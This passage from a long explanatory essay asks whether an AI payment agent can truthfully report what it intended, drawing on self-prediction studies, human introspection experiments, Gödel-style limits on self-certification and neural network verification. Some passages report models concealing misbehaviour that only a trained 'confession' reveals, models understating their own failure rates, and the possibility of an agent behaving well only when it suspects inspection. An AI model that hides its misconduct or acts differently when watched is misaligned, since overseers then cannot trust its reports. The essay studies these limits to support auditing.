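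A lack of differences between models can't explain this. Models agreed closely on which exam subjects were hard, but on some tests of agents following company policies, nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to each model. When models were given the exact questions, adding their answers about themselves slightly improved predictions based on other models' behaviour, though even that improvement may reflect careful reading of the questions.

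On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description consistently predicted a lower rate for "you" than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, although its measured rate varied by subject. A bank that has to rely on such answers would do better to ask what a typical agent would do. Measuring how similar agents behave would be better still.

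### Why the results differ

The studies test different kinds of knowledge. A network can compute the next word it would write, and therefore that word's second character, in a single forward pass, but no single pass contains the rate at which it gives in to pushback across dozens of subjects. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is why training can produce the first kind of self-prediction without improving the second. Questions about causes are hard for another reason. To determine whether a different variable name would have changed its answer, a model has to compare what it did with a run that never took place.

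The outside models also differ between studies. Mayne and colleagues used outside models that had given the same answer as the model they were explaining but had no training on its behaviour. They should be easier to beat than an outside model trained on thousands of examples, yet the model explaining itself did better by only a few points. Even Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction when models had to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user pushed back. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 percent.

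One disagreement is harder to explain. Li and her collaborators planted hints in questions, trained models to say whether removing the hint would change their answer, and found that the models were more accurate about themselves than about each other. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage with the same pair of models and a wider range of edits. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn its general habits before it can learn anything from its internal state. Learning those habits would take more examples when they are more varied.

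Karvonen and colleagues' test is the closest match to the disputed payment, because it concerns what caused one particular output in a realistic conversation. It is also one of the tests where the insider had no advantage. The more favourable results mostly concern short answers the model hasn't yet given, or show an advantage too small to settle a dispute about a single case.

### Can training make the reports dependable?

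Ordinary training does little to reward a model for describing itself accurately, so researchers have tried rewarding this directly. In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a GPT-5 model to follow its answer, on request, with a confession, which is an account of whether it had kept to its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it cheated. In situations unlike those in training, the model often admitted misbehaviour that its answer had concealed, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

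A confession such as "I paid without checking the purchase order" would be useful to the bank, which could check it against the logs. But it concerns what the agent did and needn't involve knowledge of what the agent was set to do. An outsider with the full record could often find the same fault. The method also relies on the grader, because training will reward a false confession if it looks honest to the grader.

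Li and her collaborators trained models to describe their own internal computations, using the results of experiments on those internals as the correct answers. In three types of task, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, and the advantage was greatest when training examples were scarce. Li argues that if a model could do this reliably, users would not need the specialist tools that researchers now need. For example, a doctor could ask a system that diagnosed acid reflux whether the patient's own suggestion had influenced the diagnosis.

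She would also do the reverse and train the model's behaviour to match its explanations. If a model says that it ignores a user's suggestions, training should make it ignore them. This could make models more predictable, but it means that a report can become true after the model gives it. This complicates an audit of past conduct, because an explanation that fits the retrained model may not fit the model that made the payment.

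The same problem arises whenever training changes the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on their own records, the models' behaviour changed, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Binder and colleagues had a better result with single answers. They deliberately changed GPT-4o's behaviour after its self-prediction training, and its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4 percent of the time and its old answers 21.7 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues kept a model's ordinary replies almost the same by penalising departures from the original model's replies, but its self-predictions became no more accurate.

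Training improves accuracy, sometimes beyond the cases it covers. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct figures for half of the imaginary shoppers and tested them on the rest. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to 0.80, the best result that they know of for people. Reports of preferences that nobody had trained into the models also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. However, the models may have used common sense to produce these last reports, because these preferences, unlike the trained ones, were not random.

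Karvonen and colleagues trained models on edits to ordinary conversations, then tested them on moral disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where the answer did change and 9 percent of those where it did not. Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, never predicted a change before training, and afterwards did so in only 11 percent of the cases where the answer changed. Its ranking of the cases had improved more than these figures show, but a user relying on its yes-or-no answers would still have missed most of the influence.

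Training models to give free-form explanations was harder than training them to make yes-or-no predictions. After training on thousands of completed investigations, the models gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models described specific experiments and confidently stated results that were often wrong. This may be the more worrying failure for an auditor, since a detailed explanation that proposes its own test looks more trustworthy than a vague one. Nguyen and colleagues had similar trouble with planted text, where training improved answers to one question about an event but not to another.

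All of these methods need examples with known answers. Plunkett and colleagues knew the answers because they had chosen the preferences, and Karvonen and colleagues because they had run the edited prompts. But if the bank can rerun the agent without the late fee, it doesn't need to ask the agent whether the fee mattered. It needs a trustworthy report when no such test is possible, for example on whether the agent behaved well only because it suspected an inspection. Nobody has correct answers to train on for such questions, so the bank would have to assume that an agent trained to answer checkable questions honestly also answers uncheckable ones honestly.

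When a test is possible, the agent's explanation can still save time by suggesting what to test. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator usually ran 5 to 15 experiments on each odd behaviour, for a total of about one or two dollars. For an overpayment of 8,460 pounds, the bank could afford to test the late fee, the supplier's earlier invoices and several other causes that the agent hadn't mentioned.

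## Do people know what they intended to say?

If a human clerk had paid the 9,400 pounds, the bank would ask her why and would probably believe a sensible answer. Psychologists began testing such explanations long before anyone tested those of language models. They change something, see whether it affects what people do, and then ask people whether it affected them.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

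Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the interviewers suggested it.

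In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the word pairs but gave other explanations, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even these reports, because of a measure they calculated for each answer:

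awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / (cued students who gave the answer − uncued students who gave it)

Depending on the answer, the number of students who reported that the cue influenced them ranged from 0 to 244 percent of the number it had probably affected.

People also named causes that had no detectable effect. In a third experiment, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour with general theories of cause and effect, as an onlooker would. Such explanations are usually right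 when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Blandfort and Pawar reached a similar conclusion about language models, whose self-descriptions seemed to come from general knowledge of AI assistants.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Critics have since reanalysed a related experiment and found evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. The best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite also shows that people can describe their own priorities well when they choose between options with clearly listed attributes.

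*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. Introspection might tell a shopper what went on in her mind while she decided, but the position of the stockings was a cause of that process, not part of it. This objection is fair, and it limits what the study shows. The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen, even though they were wrong about why.

### Defending a choice they hadn't made

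The detergent experiment can't show that any particular student was wrong, because about one in ten would have said "Tide" without the cue. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

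People immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent. Including suspicions they mentioned only afterwards, they detected at most 26 percent. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the woman they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, which can't have been the real reason. Others praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face, so they had kept some trace of the original choice.

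Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of choices that nobody had tampered with. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up many of their ordinary explanations too, but the similarity doesn't establish this, because true and false explanations can sound alike. The bank therefore couldn't judge a clerk's explanation by how sure she sounded.

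The result has held up with other materials. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, moved the face experiment to a computer and gave 80 people a button for "I actually prefer the other face". Participants still accepted the unwanted face in 77 percent of ordinary swaps. The button makes it less likely that people were too polite to object, and Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. But Hall and Johansson worked on all of these studies, so the replications are not independent.

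Earlier experiments suggested that people come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose, sometimes for at least a week. But when Vogel and colleagues offered the same pairs again, they found no statistically significant change after ordinary swaps, though they did find one when they had also interfered with the mouse.

In that version, the cursor veered towards the wrong face, but the computer displayed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face in 59 percent of trials, with great confidence. They had correctly sensed that something was wrong with the movement, and apparently concluded that the outcome must be wrong too. Lederman and Mahowald suspect something similar happens in language models that detect an injected concept and then wrongly identify it as "apple".

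### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, came closest to Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread". Their 78 Swedish speakers had to name the colour of the letters on a screen and ignore the word they spelled. When "green" appeared in grey letters, the right answer was "grey". The researchers recorded some of each person's answers. Later, as the person said "grey" into a microphone, soundproofed headphones played their own recording of "green", or the reverse. The Swedish words, *grå* and *grön*, sound fairly similar. Immediately afterwards, the question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen.

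When the swaps were well timed, people detected 32 percent of them and were certain about only 4 percent. When the timing was poorer, they detected more than half. The table shows what happened in the 91 trials where they noticed nothing.

| Response after an unnoticed swap | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reported the word they had heard | 35 |
| Corrected themselves, for example with "I mean grey" | 15 |
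| Gave the word they had really said, but later explained that they were correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Unclear | 14 |

In the 77 trials in the first three rows, people believed they had said the word they heard in the headphones. These trials make up 85 percent of the unnoticed swaps and half of the 155 swaps the researchers analysed.

But the question on the screen was about what people had said, not what they had meant to say. In 42 trials, people corrected a mistake they hadn't made. They were wrong about what they had said but right about what they had meant to say, although they could have worked out the intended word from the colour they had just seen. Even the 35 answers that repeated the word in the headphones don't show that people had forgotten which word they meant to say. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can misidentify their own words than that they don't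 know what they intended to say.

Critics who counted every swap put the detection rate at 73 percent. In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) defend leaving out all trials after a person's first detection, because from then on people were listening for tricks. When they count only each person's first swap, the rate is 38 percent. This lower rate seems the better guide to everyday speech, but the critics' figure suggests that people have information about their own words that they use once they are suspicious. Claude Opus 4.5 also detected more planted text when Wang and colleagues warned it.

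The critics also thought that naming colours while ignoring words left people with too little attention to monitor their speech. Lind and colleagues reply that the task made monitoring unusually easy, since every answer was plainly right or wrong and people had just seen the colour. They agree they need to try more natural tasks. They also expect the trick to fail if the planted word makes no sense, as when someone names a picture of a cat and hears "mat". Claude could similarly disown "bread" because it was such a strange reply.

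### Comparing speech with a plan

On the standard theory, which the psychologist Willem Levelt did much to develop, a speaker turns a message into words, then sounds, then movements, and notices mistakes by comparing the results with her plan. Slips of the tongue give this theory some support. Someone who says "a cuff of coffee" has used the "f" of a word still to come, so they must already have prepared part of that word. The poems that Claude planned from the line break gave similar evidence.

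Speakers can also monitor their speech without waiting to hear themselves. *On the interplay between speech perception and production* describes an internal model that predicts how an intended sound will come out, which lets speakers adjust a vowel just after they begin it. Dell and Oppenheim review research on slips in silent inner speech. People could hardly report such slips if they had to hear their voices to notice a mistake.

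In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues propose that speakers often begin with only a rough idea of what they mean and work out the rest by hearing themselves speak. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes several half-formed versions of a sentence competing until one wins, so that people often learn exactly what they are saying as they say it. The auditory cortex responds less to a speaker's own unaltered voice than to a recording of it, so Lind and colleagues accept that the brain has advance information about its own speech, but they doubt that this information includes the full meaning.

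The colour experiment can't show which of the two theories is right. It shows that what people hear can outweigh whatever plan they had, but they must have selected "grey" to say it. Perhaps people plan a single colour name fully and a remark at a dinner party only roughly. If so, how well speakers know what they intended would depend on how much they had planned before they spoke.

In Singh and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people learn about their own mental states by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. A clerk would still know more about her own payment than her manager does, but only because she has better evidence, including memories of her inner speech and of what she was looking at. Singh and colleagues point out that this kind of introspection is easier to achieve than the kind they look for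 in language models. On Carruthers's account, a model that identifies its own text by the style may be doing something similar to what people do, though with much less evidence.

### Would the same standard excuse people?

Human clerks misreport their reasons, and sometimes even their choices and words, but their employers still hold them to account. So the bank may still be able to hold someone to account for the agent's payment even if the agent can't reliably report what it was set to pay.

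This argument from parity removes one objection, but it does not show that the agent can itself be accountable, or that its reports are as good as a clerk's. People are far more reliable in plain cases than the experiments might suggest. When Lind and colleagues did not alter the sound, people correctly repeated what they had said 99.4 percent of the time. Experimenters needed hidden cards and soundproofed headphones to mislead people. A clerk who pays a supplier normally knows she is doing so without watching herself, which is the kind of knowledge Anscombe thought intention required. Employers and courts mostly ask about plain matters, such as whether she knew an invoice was false, and seldom ask why she slightly preferred one of two similar options.

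The clerk will also remember the payment next week, and she can lose her job over it. If she keeps her job, she has a reason to be more careful. Reprimanding an agent doesn't change its weights, and its next conversation may contain no trace of the reprimand. Its developer can retrain it, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a wrongdoer. These differences give the bank good reason not to treat the agent as an accountable employee. But they don't excuse the bank or the developer, since both last long enough to pay a fine and change their practices.

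Copying makes the agent's mistakes more dangerous as well. Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of misreading an unusual invoice. If each of them handles one, the bank can expect about 10 mistakes and will very rarely get more than 20. Now suppose it uses 1,000 copies of one agent at temperature 0, and there is a 1 percent chance that the invoice's layout confuses the model. The expected number is still 10, but the bank will get either none or 1,000. For n payments and an error probability of p, the standard deviations are

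clerks: √(n p (1 − p)) = 3.1

copies: n √(p (1 − p)) = 99.5

The bank also can't check one copy's explanation by asking another, since both may give the same wrong answer. Human errors aren't fully independent either, as the shoppers showed when they shared a preference for the right-hand stockings. But a thousand clerks are much less alike than a thousand copies.

On the other hand, investigators can run each test on a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of the previous one, which is impossible with a person. This let Karvonen and colleagues test one small edit after another on the same prompt. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't send the same shopper back to the table with the stockings in a different order and no memory of her first visit. Lind and colleagues had to discard 129 trials because people who had detected one swap were no longer naive.

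Investigators can also alter a model's activations, as Anthropic's researchers did with the planned word "rabbit". They can't do anything as precise to a clerk's brain. So the bank has less reason to trust the agent's account than the clerk's, but more ways to investigate without relying on that account, if the bank has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model.

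## Is there a proof that no system can fully know itself?

The experiments so far found limits in particular models, and better training might remove some of them. Several writers claim to have proved a permanent limit, that no sufficiently powerful system can fully know or certify itself. Their proofs mostly elaborate one short argument that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing made famous in the 1930s.

### Doing the opposite

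Suppose the bank builds a predictor into its payment agent. Before the agent answers any yes-or-no question, the predictor works out what the answer will be, and the agent can read the prediction. A bored clerk types, "Look up your predicted answer to this question and give the opposite." If the predictor outputs "yes", the agent answers "no", and the other way round. A better predictor would fail too, because the answer depends on the prediction. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answer a and the prediction p satisfy

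a = 1 − p

but a correct prediction requires a = p. Both can hold only if p is one half, which is neither yes nor no.

Letting the predictor give probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A prediction of 0.5 would be right if the agent answered yes half the time, but the clerk can change her instruction to "Answer yes if your predicted probability of yes is below 0.5, and otherwise answer no". Every probability is then wrong. The predictor can avoid being wrong only if it may output "don't know" or if the agent can't read its prediction.

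Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because they often set it out as a table. The table could represent a system's model of itself, with a numbered row for each behaviour, a numbered column for each input, and the behaviour's answer to that input in each cell.

| Behaviour | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

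The answers on the diagonal are yes, yes, no. Reversing them gives no, no, yes, and this behaviour can't be anywhere on the list, however long the list is, because it differs from each row at that row's own number. If s(a, b) is the self-model's entry for behaviour a on input b, and f swaps yes and no, the missing behaviour is

d(a) = f(s(a, a))

If d were row k, then s(k, k) would equal f(s(k, k)), and swapping yes and no always changes the answer.

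In *Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack infers that every self-model has a permanent blind spot. A larger model has a longer table, but that table also has a diagonal. The mathematics is right, but d is only a pattern of answers, and the argument doesn't show that the system ever behaves that way. If the payment agent never consults its self-model to contradict it, the missing row may be irrelevant to its payments.

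*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends this kind of reasoning to any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers things. Whatever the laws of physics are, each device has at least one yes-or-no fact about its universe that it can't reliably get right. For example, it can't correctly answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer to this be no?" A later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), relates the proofs to the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

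### What Gödel's second theorem forbids

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer could list its theorems.

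The proof relies on the fact that statements about proofs can be coded as statements about numbers. Gödel constructed a statement G in a system F that amounts to "F does not prove G." If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within F itself, which gives

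F ⊢ Con(F) → G

where ⊢ means "proves" and Con(F) is the statement that F is consistent. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, and a consistent F never does.

A stronger system can often prove that F is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. A proof within F would be poor reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. F's inability to prove its own consistency also depends on how much arithmetic it contains. The logician Dan Willard found much weaker systems that do prove their own consistency, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

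Martin Löb proved a related result in 1955. For any statement P, ordinary arithmetic can prove "if arithmetic proves P, then P is true" only when it already proves P. Arithmetic therefore cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true.

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, which isn't a formal system. If its "theorems" were everything it would assert in some conversation, they would contradict each other, and Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) describes a more suitable agent, which has a reasoning system, a predictor and a model of itself. Suppose this agent tries to prove that its prediction error will stay small on every course of events for all time. The paper reasonably infers from Gödel's theorem that the agent has no guarantee of finding such a proof. But many statements about infinitely many cases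 have short proofs, and an agent that can't prove its own consistency may still prove this one.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, assumes a fully general system. Any formal framework that can describe such a system must contain arithmetic, so some true statements about the system's safety may have no proof in that framework. He accepts that this doesn't settle the question for a single finite machine. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers could avoid the problem by building only finite systems that are certain to halt, because someone could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita replies that the check could take impossibly long and would cover only the present system, not whatever it changed itself into. The bank's agent doesn't rewrite its own weights, so the second objection applies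 to it only when the developer sends an update.

### Certificates that a system issues to itself

In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, Spivack applies the diagonal argument to certification. He considers any property that depends on what a system does and that only some systems have, such as being aligned with human wishes. A "total internal self-certifier" would be a procedure that the system runs on itself and correctly answers yes or no in every case. Spivack claims that no system can have one if it is "diagonal-capable", meaning it can represent its own computations and pose questions about them.

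Suppose the agent contains a certifier that decides whether a program has the property "never pays an unapproved invoice". Someone gives the agent a program that runs the certifier on its own code. If the certifier approves the program, it pays an unapproved invoice, and otherwise it pays nothing, so the certifier is wrong either way.

Spivack checked his proof with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to decide whether the premises describe a real AI system. Spivack's *Research Abstracts* states the premises more exactly. One of them, a fixed-point premise, roughly guarantees that the certifier must judge contrary programs like the one above. Spivack accepts that without this premise, a total internal verifier can exist. He asserts that all capable AI systems are diagonal-capable,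 but a certifier for an agent that can only fill in a payment form might never have to judge a contrary program.

He published the work himself and mentions no peer review. It belongs to a series of 93 papers that also claims to derive much of particle physics from the idea of a self-contained universe. That is a reason to be cautious about the series, but the theorem on self-certification is close to results logicians have accepted for decades.

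Spivack's practical conclusions are less secure than the theorem. He writes that an AI system's report of its own alignment is not evidence that it is aligned. This doesn't follow, because a certifier that failed on one contrived program and was right about everything else would not be "total" but would still provide excellent evidence. The experiments on self-report give much better reasons for doubt. Spivack also says that the theorem doesn't limit verification by outsiders, and in *Representational Incompleteness* he accepts that researchers can widen what a system can certify about itself.

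*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a similar result about whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence. No computable procedure can correctly sort all admissible agents into those that qualify and those that don't, including any procedure that an agent runs on itself. But this result is about the whole class of agents. For any single agent, either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no" gives the right answer. An agent could therefore be right about its own status, but it would be difficult to establish that it was.

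*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) draws conclusions that its proof doesn't support. Its theorem is that a finite formal system can't generate at least one particular statement about its own limits. From this it concludes that no AI system can come to understand its fundamental limits unaided, and that a model which states that it has limitations must have got the idea from people. But a system that can't generate one statement about its limits may still be able to generate others. Gödel's theorem is a counterexample to the broad claim, since ordinary arithmetic can prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

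Majumdar's paper, Gumbau Mezquita's, *A Non-Formulable Theorem* and *Dual Computational Horizons* are all preprints, which researchers can post without peer review.

### A question that a trustworthy system must leave to others

The most carefully stated of the recent results is in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a refereed paper by Panigrahy and Sharan from the FORC 2026 symposium. They study systems that either solve a problem or answer "don't know", and prove that no such system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. A human-level system must have some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

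One of their tasks is to decide whether a program finishes on every input. They build a program called Gödel_program around the system they are testing, A. Its input is another program, P, and a record of A examining P. Gödel_program first checks that A could have produced the record. If the record passes and ends with A declaring that P always finishes, Gödel_program runs P on that same input and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops at once.

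If A is accurate, Gödel_program always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly declared to finish. But an accurate A can't declare this. If it did, someone could give Gödel_program its own code and the record of that declaration. Gödel_program would then run itself on the same input, and each run would start another without end, making the declaration false. Yet anyone who trusts A can conclude from this reasoning that the program finishes.

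The user succeeds because the program was built around A and not around her, so her success doesn't show that people are cleverer than machines. A second AI system that trusted A could solve the problem too, and the user could fail in the same way on a program built around her judgement. If A's developer trains a new version to solve the problem, Panigrahy and Sharan can build another program around that version. They distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's work that human minds surpass any machine. A common objection to that argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

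The problem remains even when everything is limited to a finite time. For any number of steps T, some program has a short proof that it won't finish within T steps, but an accurate A has to answer "don't know" about that program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. If T is a trillion, a person who trusts A could write the proof on a postcard, while A would need about a trillion steps to reach the answer.

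Allowing some error doesn't remove the limit either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system whose stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth. They build a program that samples the system's verdicts to estimate whether it answers "halts" more than half the time, then does the opposite. This is essentially the clerk's second instruction to the payment agent. The program halts with at least 99 percent probability, yet the system has to abstain every time.

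### Ordinary invoices

All these failures occur on inputs designed around the system's own judgement. "How much will you pay on this invoice?" isn't such an input unless the invoice contains an instruction to defy the agent's own prediction. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that general-purpose systems may come to call themselves often enough to make self-referential problems less unusual. A clerk can produce any number of contrary requests by rewording one, but that doesn't show how often the agent will receive one at work.

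The theorems also don't explain the failures researchers have observed. Binder and colleagues' models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they were about to write, and nothing in that task makes a model do the opposite of what it predicts. We can't use a diagonal argument to determine whether better training would fix this.

Another common thought is that a program can't contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem refutes this. The trick works in English too:

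Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it exactly. It has two parts, a command and a quoted description of the command, and the reader uses the description twice. Kleene's theorem generalises the trick. For any computable procedure Q that takes a program's code and an input x, there is a program e whose output on x is

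φ_e(x) = Q(e, x)

In other words, whatever a programmer can calculate about a program's code, some program can calculate about its own.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated machine. They say this doesn't show that current language models do anything similar. They credit the models only with "quasi-introspection", partly because a model has incomplete access to itself and does a limited amount of computation in each forward pass. Kleene's theorem supports self-knowledge by giving programs access to their own code, but it also supplies the programs that defeat predictors, because a contrary program needs its own code before it can query a predictor about itself.

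A program that has its own code can still need a lot of computation to predict its output. Suppose it tries to work out its current answer by simulating its entire current run, and the run takes t steps. The simulation takes at least t steps, and reporting the result takes at least one more, so t ≥ t + 1. No finite number satisfies this, so the program would never finish.

A separate copy avoids this regress. If the clerk runs a second copy of the agent with the same weights, inputs, settings and random seed, it will arrive at the same payment unless rounding differences between runs change the result. Her prediction is exact, but it requires a full run. She can even predict an agent that would act to contradict her prediction, provided she keeps the result to herself. Adding it to the agent's input would make the agent's run different from the one she copied.

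### Remembering is a different problem

A diagonal argument produces a contradiction only when the fact in question depends on the answer, as when an agent does the opposite of what it predicted. The clerk asks her question after the payment, when the agent's answer cannot change whether it was set to pay 940, so no such contradiction arises.

A few lines of ordinary code would be enough to record an intended output in the simplest sense. Before each random draw, the software stores the token with the highest score, then compares it with the token that appears in the text. If it has stored "940" and the text reads "9", it reports a mismatch. Even if the program could not predict its own next report or prove anything about itself, it would still give the clerk the right answer.

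Prediction, proof and memory therefore involve different questions about the agent. A prediction might concern tomorrow's invoice, while a proof that the agent never overpays would have to cover every invoice it could receive. The disputed payment is a single past event, and a system may still have a good record of it even if it fails at prediction and proof.

Wolpert's theorem covers memory, so no device can correctly recall every fact that someone might ask it about. But the failure that the theorem guarantees can come from a question about the device's own present answer, and the question "Were you set to pay 940?" doesn't have to depend on that answer.

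A simpler argument shows that a system can't store, in one part of itself, a record that distinguishes every state the whole could have been in. If a system has n bits in total and uses m of them for memory, with m smaller than n, it has 2^n possible states but only 2^m possible records. With 10 bits in total and 9 for memory, that is 1,024 states and 512 records, so some different states must share a record. But the clerk only needs the agent to have kept one figure and to use it when she asks, and 14 bits are enough to record any whole number of pounds under 10,000. Lindsey's experiment with "bread", and the later swaps of stored activations, suggest that some models do this at least partly, but only further experiments can establish how reliably.

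### Who checks the self-check?

A system that can run programs that refer to the system itself still can't contain a checker that correctly answers every question about its own behaviour. The bank should therefore not expect any general-purpose agent, however advanced, to fully certify its own behaviour. It can still ask for narrower checks, such as whether each payment matches a stored amount.

The other limit applies even to the narrow check, because the agent can't guarantee from inside that the check is sound. Gödel and Löb made this precise for formal systems, but the practical difficulty doesn't depend on logic. Suppose a bug makes the comparison routine report "match" whatever the two amounts are. If the agent uses the routine to test the routine, it gets another "match". A second internal routine could catch this bug, but then the bank would have to ask what had tested that one. The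 records can also be wrong while the comparison works correctly, as happened when G. and Lindsey swapped a model's stored activations.

Someone outside the agent can do better by creating mismatches on purpose. If the bank alters the stored amount in 200 test payments and the routine reports 197 of them, the bank knows that the routine missed 3. The bank should also run unaltered payments, because a routine that always reported a mismatch would catch all 200.

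## Can anyone prove that a large network does what was intended?

An outsider who checks the agent avoids the circularity of a self-check, so the bank might hope for a proof that the agent will do what the bank intends on every invoice. Programmers can prove that some ordinary software works as intended, for instance that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order. For a large network, someone would have to state the bank's intention as a precise property, and a computer would have to check that the property holds for every input. If that check takes too much computation, the bank has to rely on tests, which support weaker conclusions.

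### Writing the intention down

Verification software needs a condition on the network's inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. "Pay suppliers what we owe them" can't be checked this way, because the debt depends on contracts and deliveries that the network may never receive data about. "If the invoice total is 940, output 940" is precise enough to check, but an agent could satisfy it and still pay for goods that never arrived.

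*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verification method of the same name and used it to check 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property was that "clear of conflict" should never be scored as the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks with a reported result. The team then learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was stricter than intended. Aircraft could also collide even if the networks satisfied every property, because the properties cover the advice and not the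 flight paths.

Properties of language are harder to state. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one attempt in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual contest for verification software. Researchers took sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot, and generated misspelled and paraphrased versions. A language model turned each version into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The software then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and some points inside may correspond to a different sentence or to none. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

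### Why exact checking is hard

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The result applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

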